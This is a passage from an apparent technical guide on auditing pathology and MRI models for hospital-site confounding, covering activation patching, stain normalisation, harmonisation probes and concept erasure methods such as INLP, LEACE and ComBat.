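As a control, an auditor can shuffle the concept labels within each hospital and recompute the difference between class averages. In the example, the resulting control direction is 0.36u + 0.6v on average, and adding it raises the output by 0.67. Most of the original effect of 0.8 therefore doesn't require correct labels within either hospital. The gap of 0.13 understates the concept's contribution of 0.2, because the shuffled "positives" come mostly from hospital A, where the concept is more common.

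### When the patched direction contains the hospital

Same-site donors are not enough if the auditor patches along a contaminated direction. The table shows the results of patching along u + 0.6v when the recipient is a negative tile from B.

| What the auditor patches | Positive donor from A | Positive donor from B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Contaminated direction only | 0.94 | 0.59 |
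| Everything except that direction | 0.26 | −0.39 |

When the donor tile comes from hospital B, patching the direction has almost three times the effect of patching the whole activation. The donor and recipient differ only along u, but the patch adds that difference along the mixed direction. This shifts the recipient 0.74 of the way towards the concept and 0.44 of the way towards hospital A, although neither tile came from A.

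Makelov and colleagues call the general problem an interpretability illusion. It arises when a patched direction combines a *disconnected* part, which differs between donor and recipient but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* part, which can affect the output but does not normally differ between them. If the model in the example ignored the concept completely, u would be disconnected, and v would be dormant among tiles from one hospital. Patching the whole activation between two B tiles would have no effect, but patching the contaminated direction would still move the output by 0.44, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the concept.

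The researchers demonstrated this in GPT-2 Small, a language model, using sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. They trained a direction in one layer so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7%, where 100% would leave no preference between the names. Patching the whole layer instead strengthened the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction connected to later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

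Patching the main stream of information between layers gave a more consistent result. The effect was 140.7% for a trained direction, 127.5% for its connected part and 123.6% for the whole activation. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that this location is less prone to the problem, and that the problem is greatest when the direction overfits a small dataset, which is a concern for medical audits with few patients.

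Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents a concept will often have a disconnected part. They also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because the 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the Makelov paper.

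Wu and colleagues' strongest objection is to the test that keeps only the connected part of a direction. They apply it to a tiny network from the original paper. For an input x, the network's three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the input to the output, yet the connected part of its direction retains only 20% of the effect.

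That figure depends on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. The misleading direction is an equal mix of the first and second values, and by the same calculation it keeps 40% of the effect, so the test would rank the two directions in the wrong order. If both parts are rescaled to length 1, each keeps the full effect. Either way, the test cannot identify the misleading direction in this network, so an auditor should not rely on it alone.

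Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a simpler check. They prove that if an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. The model in the example is linear, so the sum is exact (0.59 − 0.39 = 0.20). In GPT-2, patching the rest of the layer would need an effect of about −55 percentage points to reconcile the part's 46.7% with the whole layer's −8%.

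They also show that the way researchers train a direction can produce the excess. In one small language model, a direction trained to make the patched answer as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, directions trained to match the effect of replacing the input came close to matching it.

For a site audit, this check works only with same-site donors. With a donor from A, patching the contaminated direction has an effect of 0.94 and patching the whole activation has an effect of 1.20, so nothing looks wrong. An auditor who patches a direction should therefore also patch the whole activation, using the same pairs of same-site images for both.

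### When the rest of the model matters

Even when a component encodes only the concept, its measured effect can depend on the hospital. Suppose an attention head encodes the concept c, the rest of the model encodes the hospital s, and the output is 0.2c + 1.0s + 0.5cs. The donor is a positive tile from hospital A (c = 1, s = 1), and the recipient is a negative tile from hospital B (c = 0, s = 0). Copying the donor's head activation into the recipient's run raises the output by 0.2. Using the same head and the same two images, copying the recipient's activation into the donor's run lowers the output from 1.7 to 1.0, a change of 0.7.

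Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two kinds of patching generally differ by an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Their formula has the same form as the one for the two-by-two design:

interaction = Y(donor, donor) − Y(donor, recipient) − Y(recipient, donor) + Y(recipient, recipient).

In each pair of brackets, the first word names the image that supplies the component's activation, and the second names the image that the rest of the model processes. In the example, the formula gives 1.7 − 0.2 − 1.0 + 0 = 0.5. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear, which is why it did not appear in the original example.

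In a nonlinear model, the maximum difference between the results of the two kinds of patching shrinks as the two images' activations become more similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw this pattern in language models. When the two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both kinds of patching gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 Small's attention heads (a rank correlation of 0.996). On two tasks with less similar sentences, the correlation was about 0.51, and it fell to 0.15 and 0.10 in larger versions of GPT-2. This is another reason to choose donors from the same hospital, which removes one large difference between the images. The auditor should still patch in both directions.

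Interactions can also hide a component that matters. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when the heads that normally supply the name are disabled. Patching a backup head on its own has little effect. A site signal could have backups too, so small effects from patching heads individually don't show that the model ignores the site.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines which explanations an experiment could distinguish. If one head feeds another, patching the earlier head makes the later one recompute, while patching the later head leaves the earlier one unchanged. Neither experiment changes both heads independently, so some interactions can't be detected. Kadu et al. considered every cubic polynomial that might describe how linearly connected components jointly affect the output. Patching one component at a time leaves 30.0%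 of the dimensions of this space untested with two components and 71.4% with five.

Results in trained models were less extreme. In 185 runs on three language models, single patches never missed an interaction of this kind completely. But in 171 of those runs, a predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square, when the researchers patched both components together than when they patched one. Kadu and colleagues also tested whether one head's effect changed when they altered an earlier head. In a well-studied part of GPT-2 Small, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Single patches can therefore give reliable answers, but confirming this requires the additional runs.

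An auditor's images can impose the same kind of limit. If every positive comes from A and every negative from B, as in the first COVID-19 datasets, patching whole activations between images can produce only two states in the example, (c = 0, s = 0) and (c = 1, s = 1). Models with outputs of 0.2c + 1.0s, 1.2c and 1.2s all give 0 in the first state and 1.2 in the second. The auditor can tell these models apart only with images from the missing combinations, or with edits that create them convincingly.

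### Interventions on medical image models

No pathology or radiology study appears to have patched activations between images matched by hospital. The case for same-site donors therefore rests on the algebra above and on experiments with language models. Three studies from late 2026 come close to hospital-matched patching in different ways.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a component that responds to text printed on chest X-rays, such as hospital labels and patient identifiers. One attention head in a general-purpose image model focused on the top-left corner in 123 of 200 COVID-19 images. When they replaced the corner with realistic-looking texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those images and hardly changed in the others. The contents of the corner therefore affect where the head attends.

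The head's focus on the corner does not show that the corner's contents affect a diagnosis. To test this, the researchers disabled the head in a model trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Predictions changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the rest, with no significant difference (p = 0.34). Disabling two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, again with no significant difference.

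Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the model also encode the text. GPT-2's backup heads make that plausible, but the results would look the same if the diagnosis didn't depend on the text at all. Comparing the diagnostic model's output before and after editing the corner would help distinguish these explanations. Patching the head from an X-ray with the same diagnosis but a different hospital label would then test whether this head carries the effect.

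*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) steers the embeddings of TCGA pathology slides. It gets candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a longer list of mostly zero values. It picks the concept that is most active in the target class compared with the original class, and finds the ten tiles where that concept is strongest. It then shifts the embeddings of selected tiles towards the average of those ten, generates new tissue images from the shifted embeddings and runs the original classifier on them.

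The edits worked as intended. Pathologists judged the edited image closer to the target class than the original in 58 of 60 assessments. In head and neck cancer, editing half of the tissue tiles raised the predicted probability that the tumour lacked human papillomavirus (HPV) to nearly 1.

HPV rates differ between the hospitals that supplied these tumours, so the chosen concept may partly reflect the hospital. The ten target tiles may also share a stain or scanner, and SCALE shifts the edited tiles towards everything those ten have in common. The study's comparisons with randomly chosen tiles and with changes to a single value test where and how to edit, but they don't hold the hospital fixed. Qin and colleagues report that colour normalisation made no meaningful difference, which argues against a simple colour effect. Other site signals could remain, since networks could still identify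 TCGA hospitals after normalisation.

An auditor could adapt the method by taking the ten target tiles from the same hospital as the slide. As a control, the auditor could steer towards tiles of the original class from a different hospital. If the control changes the prediction nearly as much, the classifier is responding largely to the hospital.

*CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) changes the image instead of the activations. Its generator produces pairs of breast tissue images from the same random noise, varying the arrangement of cells, the shape of nuclei or the stain colour while keeping the other settings fixed. The paper compares how strongly a model responds to the biological changes and to the stain changes. This resembles a two-by-two design, because the generator can produce any requested combination of nuclear shape and stain colour, including those that are rare in the original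 slides.

Stain colour is only part of a site signature, however. The generator was also trained on TCGA, where tumour features and hospitals are associated, so requesting larger nuclei might also add the texture of slides from hospitals where such nuclei are common. Singhal and Rai check the generated cells and colours against the requested settings. Applying a site probe to both images in each pair would show whether the edit also changed the apparent hospital.

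## Why normalising stain or scanner appearance is not enough

If stain and scanner produce much of the site signature, one remedy is to correct the images before the model processes them. In pathology, *stain normalisation* adjusts each slide's colours towards those of a reference. In MRI, *image harmonisation* gives scans from different sites a common appearance. Both can make images from different hospitals look alike to a person, but a newly trained probe can usually still predict which hospital an image came from.

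### Two ways to normalise a stain

Reinhard normalisation comes from photo editing and matches the average and spread of an image's colours to those of a reference:

1. Convert each pixel from red, green and blue to three other channels: lightness, yellow–blue and red–green. These are nearly uncorrelated, so software can adjust each one separately.
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, in the image and in the reference.
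3. Replace every value x with x′ = (σ_ref / σ_image) × (x − μ_image) + μ_ref.
4. Convert the result back to red, green and blue.

This works well if both images contain the same mixture of tissue. Suppose two tiles have identical staining, with a darkness of 1.0 for nuclei and 0.4 for everything else, but nuclei cover 60% of the tumour tile and only 30% of the reference. The tumour tile then has a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.58 and 0.27 for the reference. Normalisation lightens the tumour's nuclei from 1.0 to 0.80 and the rest of the tile from 0.4 to 0.24, although the stain needed no correction. At a hospital with denser tumours, this would happen systematically.

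Macenko normalisation estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains. Dyes absorb light multiplicatively: if one layer lets through 10% of the red light, two layers let through 1%. In *A method for normalizing histology slides for quantitative analysis* (2009), Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues therefore convert each colour value to *optical density*,

OD = −log₁₀(I),

where I is the colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. One layer of this dye has a density of 1 and two layers have a density of 2, so density is proportional to the amount of dye, and the densities of two dyes add up. A pixel's three densities are hH + eE, where H and E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, written as vectors of length 1, and h and e are the amounts. The method works as follows:

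1. Convert the pixels to optical density and discard those below 0.15, which contain almost no stain.
2. Find the plane that best fits the remaining pixels, using singular value decomposition. Mixtures of two dyes all lie in one plane.
3. Measure each pixel's angle within that plane. Amounts of dye can't be negative, so every mixture lies between the two pure stains. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles as H and E, which is less sensitive to noise than taking the extremes.
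4. Solve for h and e at each pixel.
5. Scale the amounts of each dye so that their 99th percentile matches the reference's.
6. Recombine the scaled amounts using the reference's H and E, then convert back to ordinary colours.

Suppose one unit of haematoxylin adds 0.6 to the red density and 0.7 to the green, and one unit of eosin adds 0.1 and 0.9. A pixel with densities of 0.65 and 1.15 must contain 1 unit of haematoxylin and 0.5 of eosin. If this slide's haematoxylin is 25% stronger than the reference's, step 5 reduces the haematoxylin from 1 unit to 0.8. If the reference's haematoxylin also adds only 0.5 to the red density, the new red density is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The pixel's red value rises from 22% to 35% of the maximum.

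Step 5 can also remove biological differences. A large h can mean a strong stain or a lot of DNA, and Macenko and colleagues acknowledge that they want to measure the DNA. If many of a slide's nuclei are malignant and rich in DNA, its 99th percentile will be high, and normalisation will make those nuclei too pale. In the original test, however, the method improved the separation between nuclei from five melanomas and seven benign moles.

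Khan and colleagues compared eight normalisation methods on slides from 66 laboratories, and none improved every badly stained image. Macenko and Vahadane normalisation both separate the stains. Macenko turned red blood cells blue, and Vahadane removed haematoxylin's blue-purple completely, although it scored highest for preserving tissue structure. Histogram matching, which copies the reference image's whole distribution of colours, gave the best colour match. But it assumes that the images show similar tissue, and this comparison suited it because all the laboratories had stained tissue from the same blocks.

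*Colour augmentation* randomly changes the colours of training images so that a network learns to recognise tissue in many shades. It leaves the test images unchanged. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared augmentation with normalisation using networks trained on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested on slides from others. One form of augmentation separates the two stains, changes the amount of each at random and recombines them. The team also trained a network to normalise images by undoing strong augmentation. According to Howard and colleagues, this network did not outperform augmentation on test data. Augmentation has to happen during training, so an auditor with a frozen foundation model can use it only when training the probe or classifier on top.

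### What remains after stain normalisation

When Howard and colleagues retrained their site-detection network on normalised TCGA slides, its average AUROC stayed above 0.850 for every method and every cancer. Converting the slides to greyscale lowered it most.

Normalisation falls short partly because it changes colour more than texture. The researchers measured simple colour statistics, such as average redness, and texture statistics, which describe how often pixels of one brightness lie next to pixels of another. They compared how much each varied between hospitals and within them. In breast cancer, normalisation made some of the colour statistics more similar between hospitals but barely changed the texture statistics. Every texture statistic still differed more between hospitals than any colour statistic did. This is unsurprising, because recolouring pixels cannot restore detail that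 a lens has blurred or remove compression marks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* makes the same criticism of normalisation, and adds that augmentation doesn't explicitly address these differences either.

Normalisation does not fully remove colour differences either. In Howard's single-hospital simulation, the AUROC for detecting the artificial stain shift was 1.00 before normalisation and at least 0.934 after it. Greyscale conversion gave the lowest value. It discards hue but keeps differences in brightness, and the artificial shift had changed both.

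Site information also continued to inflate other predictions. Without correction, preserved-site cross-validation lowered the scores of 91.1% of the predictable features. With normalisation or augmentation, it still lowered the scores of 84.6% to 89.1% of them, depending on the method. Scores for predicting ancestry in breast cancer fell sharply with every method.

Howard and colleagues nevertheless recommend normalisation and augmentation, because several studies report better accuracy on outside data with them. They suggest that making the differences between slides subtler may lead a model to learn biology instead. Their own results offer some support. Without correction, 35.7% of the predictable features became undetectable at new hospitals, compared with 26.8% after Reinhard normalisation and 17.5% after Macenko. They warn against going much further, because converting slides to greyscale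 probably discards useful biological information and texture is closely tied to the tumour itself.

Foundation-model embeddings can still be used to identify the hospital after normalisation. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) normalised tiles with both methods, computed new embeddings with nine models and retrained the site probes. For most models, linear probes still identified the hospital with over 80% accuracy among five contributors of lung-cancer slides (chance is 20%) and over 97% between two Dutch hospitals (chance is 50%). Normalisation reduced accuracy more for classifiers based on distances between embeddings. It therefore seems to remove the most prominent site differences but leave subtler ones that a trained probe can find.

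They also trained tumour probes on data in which every tumour tile came from one of the Dutch hospitals and every normal tile from the other, then tested them with the hospitals swapped. A probe that detected only the hospital would get every test tile wrong. Normalisation helped, but accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%, so the embeddings did contain usable information about tumour.

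Results for other tasks are mixed. In *Beyond Diagnostic Performance*, normalisation helped on only some outside datasets. On one of them, it changed the accuracy of two foundation models by 13 and 12 percentage points in opposite directions. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) measured how strongly embeddings reflect the slide a tile came from, and Macenko normalisation reduced this by only 5.5% to 20.5%, depending on the model.

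*SemaNorm* (2026) reports that normalisation can shift the embeddings even of models that are relatively insensitive to stain. The auditor should therefore retrain the concept probe on normalised images before comparing its scores. If a probe trained on the original embeddings does worse on the new ones, the cause may simply be this shift.

### Simulating a stain instead of removing it

The same separation of stains can be used to test a model. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, change a slide's stain by a known amount and measure the effect on the model's predictions:

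1. Choose target stains from a library. Theirs contains the measured colours and intensities of 11 staining conditions, each digitised on seven scanners.
2. Estimate the stain colours and intensities of each test slide, using Macenko's method on ten tiles.
3. Recombine each slide's dyes with the target's colours or intensities, then run the model on the result.

The researchers used four targets: weak staining, strong staining, two dyes of similar colour and two dyes of clearly different colour. The models predicted microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in 738 patients with colorectal cancer. The researchers trained 300 of these models on TCGA slides, using embeddings from three foundation models, and took six from earlier publications.

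On the original slides, AUROCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Across the original and simulated stains, the gap between a model's best and worst AUROC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079 and was only weakly related to accuracy (r = −0.28). Only ten of the 306 models had both an AUROC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Models built on UNI2-h were more robust than those built on Virchow2, although Virchow2 has the better robustness index. The index covers every difference between centres but excludes the classifier, whereas this test includes the classifier but covers only the stain.

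The simulated slides are in effect partly normalised because they all receive the same target colours or intensities, so the results also suggest that the choice of reference matters when normalising. No target was best for every model. Strong staining gave the highest AUROC for 127 models but lowered another model's AUROC by more than four percentage points.

Simulating stains is useful for an audit mainly because the tissue stays the same. If a model's output for a slide changes with the simulated stain, its prediction depends on the stain. The auditor should compare scores slide by slide, because AUROC won't reveal a shift that affects all slides equally. Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A model that passes may still rely on other parts of the site signature, since the simulation leaves out section thickness, fixation, sharpness and compression.

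### A site probe that fails on harmonised brain scans

In MRI, researchers often judge harmonisation with a *frozen site probe*, which they train on the original scans and apply unchanged to the harmonised ones. If its accuracy drops, they conclude that harmonisation has removed the site signal. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (Islam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning on 1,112 structural brain scans from the 17 sites of ABIDE-I.

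They used one horizontal slice per person and seven harmonisation methods. Two methods, histogram matching and NeuroCombat, adjust brightness statistically, and the other five use neural networks to generate a new image. Some methods had two settings or two random draws, which made ten sets of harmonised images. For most methods, the target was the appearance of scans from New York University (NYU), the largest site. The test set contained 90 people from the other 16 sites, so guessing the site would give a balanced accuracy of 0.06.

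The frozen probe scored 0.95 on the original test scans. The researchers then repeated its training with five random seeds and trained five probes for four times as long. None of these probes was trained on harmonised images. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the image sets.

| Images tested | Frozen probe | Same training, five seeds | Longer training, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.95 | 0.81–0.98 | 1.00 |
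| Histogram matching | 0.44 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.55–0.68 |
| CycleGAN | 0.31 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.44–0.54 |
| StarGAN, aggressive setting | 0.21 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.65–0.81 |
| Diffusion, first draw | 0.37 | 0.24–0.63 | 0.52–0.59 |
| HACA3 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.07 | not tested | not tested |

On the same CycleGAN images, the score ranged from 0.13 to 0.59 depending only on the seed, so a researcher could have reported either near-complete removal of the site signal or a modest reduction. The researcher could not have identified the unreliable probes from their accuracy on the original scans, since one probe scored 0.98 on those scans but 0.20 on the CycleGAN images. Longer training made the scores more consistent and, for most methods, higher.

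The blur was a control that did not harmonise the scans. It moved their brightness further from NYU's, yet it reduced the frozen probe's accuracy to chance. The probe assigned almost every blurred scan to Yale, which suggests that it failed because the images were unfamiliar. On the CycleGAN, diffusion and aggressive StarGAN images, by contrast, most of its errors were NYU predictions. Checking which site the probe predicts therefore distinguishes the blur from these methods, but it can't show whether site information remains in the images.

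Similarity to the original image is also a poor measure of success. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of this similarity, is highest when a method changes nothing, and it was higher for the blur than for CycleGAN or diffusion. The method with the highest ratio moved the brightness distribution only a quarter as far towards NYU's as CycleGAN did.

### Retraining the probe after a correction

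Islam and colleagues then trained new probes on the harmonised slices. For histogram matching, CycleGAN and diffusion, probes trained on the original slices scored 0.33 to 0.45, while the new probes scored 0.87 to 0.91. For HACA3, a published network used with its original weights, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

A probe frozen before a correction checks for site signal only in its original direction, so it can miss signal that the correction has moved. Suppose the difference between two hospitals' average embeddings is (10, 0) before the correction and (0, 3) afterwards. After the correction, a frozen probe with weights (1, 0) gives both hospitals the same average score, but a new probe with weights (0, 1) can still separate them if embeddings vary little within each hospital.

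The site probe therefore needs retraining after any correction to the images or embeddings. A high score from the new probe doesn't prove that the correction failed, because the remaining site information may come from anatomy. On the original scans, the outline of the head alone identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86. Some of this may come from how each site positioned people or set the voxel size, and some from whom it recruited. Age, sex and diagnosis alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.22.

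The last figure also means a perfect correction should not reduce a site probe to chance. If sites recruited people of different ages and the corrected images still show age, a good probe should do somewhat better than 0.06.

Two further controls help locate the remaining differences. A *shape-only* probe receives just the outline of the head or brain, and an *intensity-only* probe receives just the distribution of brightness values. On HACA3's images, the intensity-only probe scored 0.71, nearly as high as the probe given the whole image. When the researchers removed the skull and scalp, image probes did no better than the shape-only probe, but the intensity-only probe still scored 0.48. HACA3 therefore left differences in brightness that head shape can't explain. Some of these differences may be biological, since brightness also depends on how much fluid and tissue a slice contains.

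An auditor can read the three retrained probes together:

| Whole image | Shape only | Intensity only | Likely source of the remaining site signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Anatomy, positioning or image geometry |
| High | Low | High | Brightness or colour, or the mix of tissue |
| High | Low | Low | Texture, sharpness or compression |
| High | High | High | Several sources, which these controls can't separate |

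For pathology slides, a black-and-white mask of the nuclei could replace the head outline, and a colour histogram could replace the brightness distribution. The mask reflects slide preparation as well as biology, because section thickness affects the measured size of nuclei and the stain affects how well software can outline them.

The MRI study covers one collection, one target site and one slice per person, with only 2 to 15 test subjects at each site. The researchers used their own untuned versions of every method except HACA3, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a frozen probe can fail while the site remains easy to decode.

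To separate the effects of equipment from those of anatomy, an auditor needs scans of the same people from several sites, or of the same slides from several machines. A successful correction should bring these paired images closer together in the embedding while preserving the difference between images with and without the concept. The auditor can measure both with the scanner-shift test described earlier, after retraining the concept probe on corrected images from other patients.

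## Erasing the site from a model's activations

Correcting the images leaves much of the site signal in place, so some researchers delete it from the activations instead. An auditor can use the same operation as a test by deleting the directions in the activations that predict the hospital, then checking whether the concept is still decodable and whether the model can still do its task. A concept probe that detected only the hospital should fail after this deletion.

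### Reading an erasure test

The test compares four scores before and after the deletion:

1. A new site probe, trained on the edited activations as after any correction, shows whether the site is still decodable.
2. A new concept probe shows whether the concept is still decodable.
3. The model's own output, computed from the edited activations without retraining, shows whether the model depended on what the auditor deleted.
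4. The same scores after deleting an equal number of random directions show how much damage any deletion does.

If the concept score stays about the same after the deletion, the concept is decodable without the deleted directions. A fall in the score is ambiguous when concept and hospital are correlated. The probe may have relied on the hospital, or the deletion may have removed part of the concept, because the concept also helps to predict the hospital. The two can also share features, for example if one hospital's scanner darkens nuclei in much the same way as malignancy does.

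### A projection that removes part of the concept

Suppose each tile from hospitals A and B has an embedding with two coordinates. The first, c, is 1 for tiles with the concept and 0 for the rest. The second, s, is 1 for tiles from A and 0 for tiles from B. Both coordinates also contain the same amount of random noise. As before, 80% of A's tiles and 20% of B's have the concept.

The simplest way to erase the hospital, called *mean projection*, is to delete the direction between the two hospitals' average embeddings. The averages are (0.8, 1) and (0.2, 0), so this direction is (0.6, 1). It includes some of the concept because A has more tiles with the concept. What remains is a single coordinate proportional to

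c − 0.6 s.

This averages 0.2 at both hospitals, so a linear site probe can't do better than guessing. Within each hospital, tiles with and without the concept still differ by 1. But A's positives are now only 0.4 above B's negatives, and pairings of the two make up 64% of all positive–negative pairs.

The table shows the effect on a concept probe that originally used only c, with enough noise to give it an AUROC of 0.90.

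| Pairs compared | Share of pairs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from A, negative from B | 64% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Both from the same hospital | 32% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Positive from B, negative from A | 4% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Erasing the hospital lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.74, even though the original probe did not use the hospital. The breakdown by pairs indicates that the probe did not merely lose a shortcut. Its AUROC for A's positives against B's negatives fell far below the within-hospital level, whereas losing a shortcut would have lowered it only to about that level. An auditor who saw only the pooled scores might wrongly conclude that much of the original result depended on the hospital.

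The erasure also leaves some information about the hospital. Among tiles with the concept, the remaining coordinate averages 0.4 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B, which separates the two hospitals with an AUROC of 0.75.

A better approach is to compare the hospitals separately among positive tiles and among negative tiles. Both comparisons give the direction (0, 1), and deleting it leaves c intact. A site probe can still reach 0.74, because a tile with the concept is more likely to come from A. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if two yes-or-no labels are correlated, no edit can make one linearly unpredictable both overall and within each class of the other, unless it also destroys the other's linear signal.

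They also calculate how well the wanted label alone predicts the unwanted one. For these hospitals, the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.6/2 = 0.80. A site probe that scores below 0.80 after an erasure may therefore be using only the concept, and forcing its score down to 0.50 would damage the concept.

### Null-space projection, LEACE and ComBat

*Iterative null-space projection* (INLP) finds the directions to delete by training site probes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the procedure:

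1. Train a linear site probe and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every embedding z with z − (w · z) w. The probe now gives all images the same score.
3. Train a new site probe on the result and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe can do no better than guessing.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each predict the site. In pathology embeddings, Kömen and colleagues found hospital signatures across several principal components, the directions in which embeddings vary most. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, so an auditor should also train a nonlinear site probe.

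*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. It proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. Erasing the site linearly therefore only requires making the hospitals' averages equal:

1. Subtract the overall average μ and *whiten* the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated.
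2. Delete the directions in which the hospitals' averages differ. There is at most one fewer of these than there are hospitals.
3. Undo the whitening and add μ back.

The edited embedding is z′ = z − W⁺PW(z − μ), where W whitens, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P picks out the directions to delete. Whitening before deleting minimizes the average squared change to the embeddings.

In a test on the language model BERT, LEACE removed information about 18 part-of-speech labels by deleting 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the labels partly predictable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) similarly found that one mean projection removed gender about as well as many rounds of INLP and disturbed other information less.

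How important a concept appears to a model can depend on the method used to erase it. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method raised it to 3.24, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. The random control shows that deleting arbitrary directions doesn't cause the damage, but not which of the two higher figures is closer to the effect of removing part-of-speech information alone.

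*ComBat* shifts and rescales the embeddings without deleting directions. Researchers developed it for gene-expression data, and it models each coordinate separately:

value = overall average + effects of known characteristics + site shift + site scale × noise.

ComBat subtracts the site shift, divides the noise by the site scale and adds the other terms back. Estimates from small sites are unreliable, so ComBat pulls each site's shifts and scales towards values typical of that site's other coordinates. *Site effects how-to and when* explains that users can list characteristics that may be confounded with site, so that ComBat preserves their effects.

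For hospitals A and B, the result depends on whether that list includes the concept. If the auditor leaves it out, ComBat subtracts about 0.8 from c at A and 0.2 at B, so A's positives again end up only 0.4 above B's negatives. If the auditor includes it, ComBat compares images with the same concept label across sites and leaves c unchanged. But when sites differ in scale, including the concept makes each corrected value depend partly on the image's own concept label, so correcting test images this way would leak the labels to the probe.

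ComBat also doesn't correct for differences between sites in how coordinates vary together. A nonlinear site probe could detect those differences even after every coordinate has the same average and spread at each site. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* addresses this problem.

In pathology, ComBat does not reliably protect classifiers from shortcuts. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained slide classifiers on embeddings from six foundation models while raising Cramér's V between class and centre from 0 to 1. They tested the classifiers on balanced data and averaged balanced accuracy over that range. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and classifier, and raised it in 14. The mean change was −0.63 percentage points. The average reflects overall accuracy as well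 as resistance to the shortcut, so a lower value doesn't show that the classifiers relied more on the centre. ComBat often helped on lymph-node slides but almost always hurt on TCGA breast-cancer slides. One possible reason for the losses is that as class and centre become more correlated, it gets harder to estimate a centre's shift without including part of the class difference.

### Erasure that creates a shortcut

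Kumar and colleagues' finding that a probe can rely on a correlated feature it doesn't need is a serious problem for null-space projection. In the earlier example with four groups of tiles, suppose the first coordinate instead encodes the hospital and the second encodes the concept. The site probe with the largest margin then weights both coordinates equally, so the projection deletes the diagonal direction between them.

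| Tile | Embedding before | Embedding after |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, concept present | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Hospital A, concept absent | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Hospital B, concept present | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Hospital B, concept absent | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A classifier that uses only the second coordinate was sound before the projection, giving every tile with the concept a score of 1 at both hospitals. Erasing the site makes it depend on the site. It now gives those tiles 0 at A and 2 at B, and it can't distinguish A's positives from B's negatives.

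Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in language models. They trained classifiers on data in which an unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then froze the classifiers and applied INLP to the activations, using data in which concept and task were correlated. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero.

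Stopping the erasure as soon as accuracy drops can be too late. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to fall after several rounds of erasure. By then, changing the unwanted concept in the text moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

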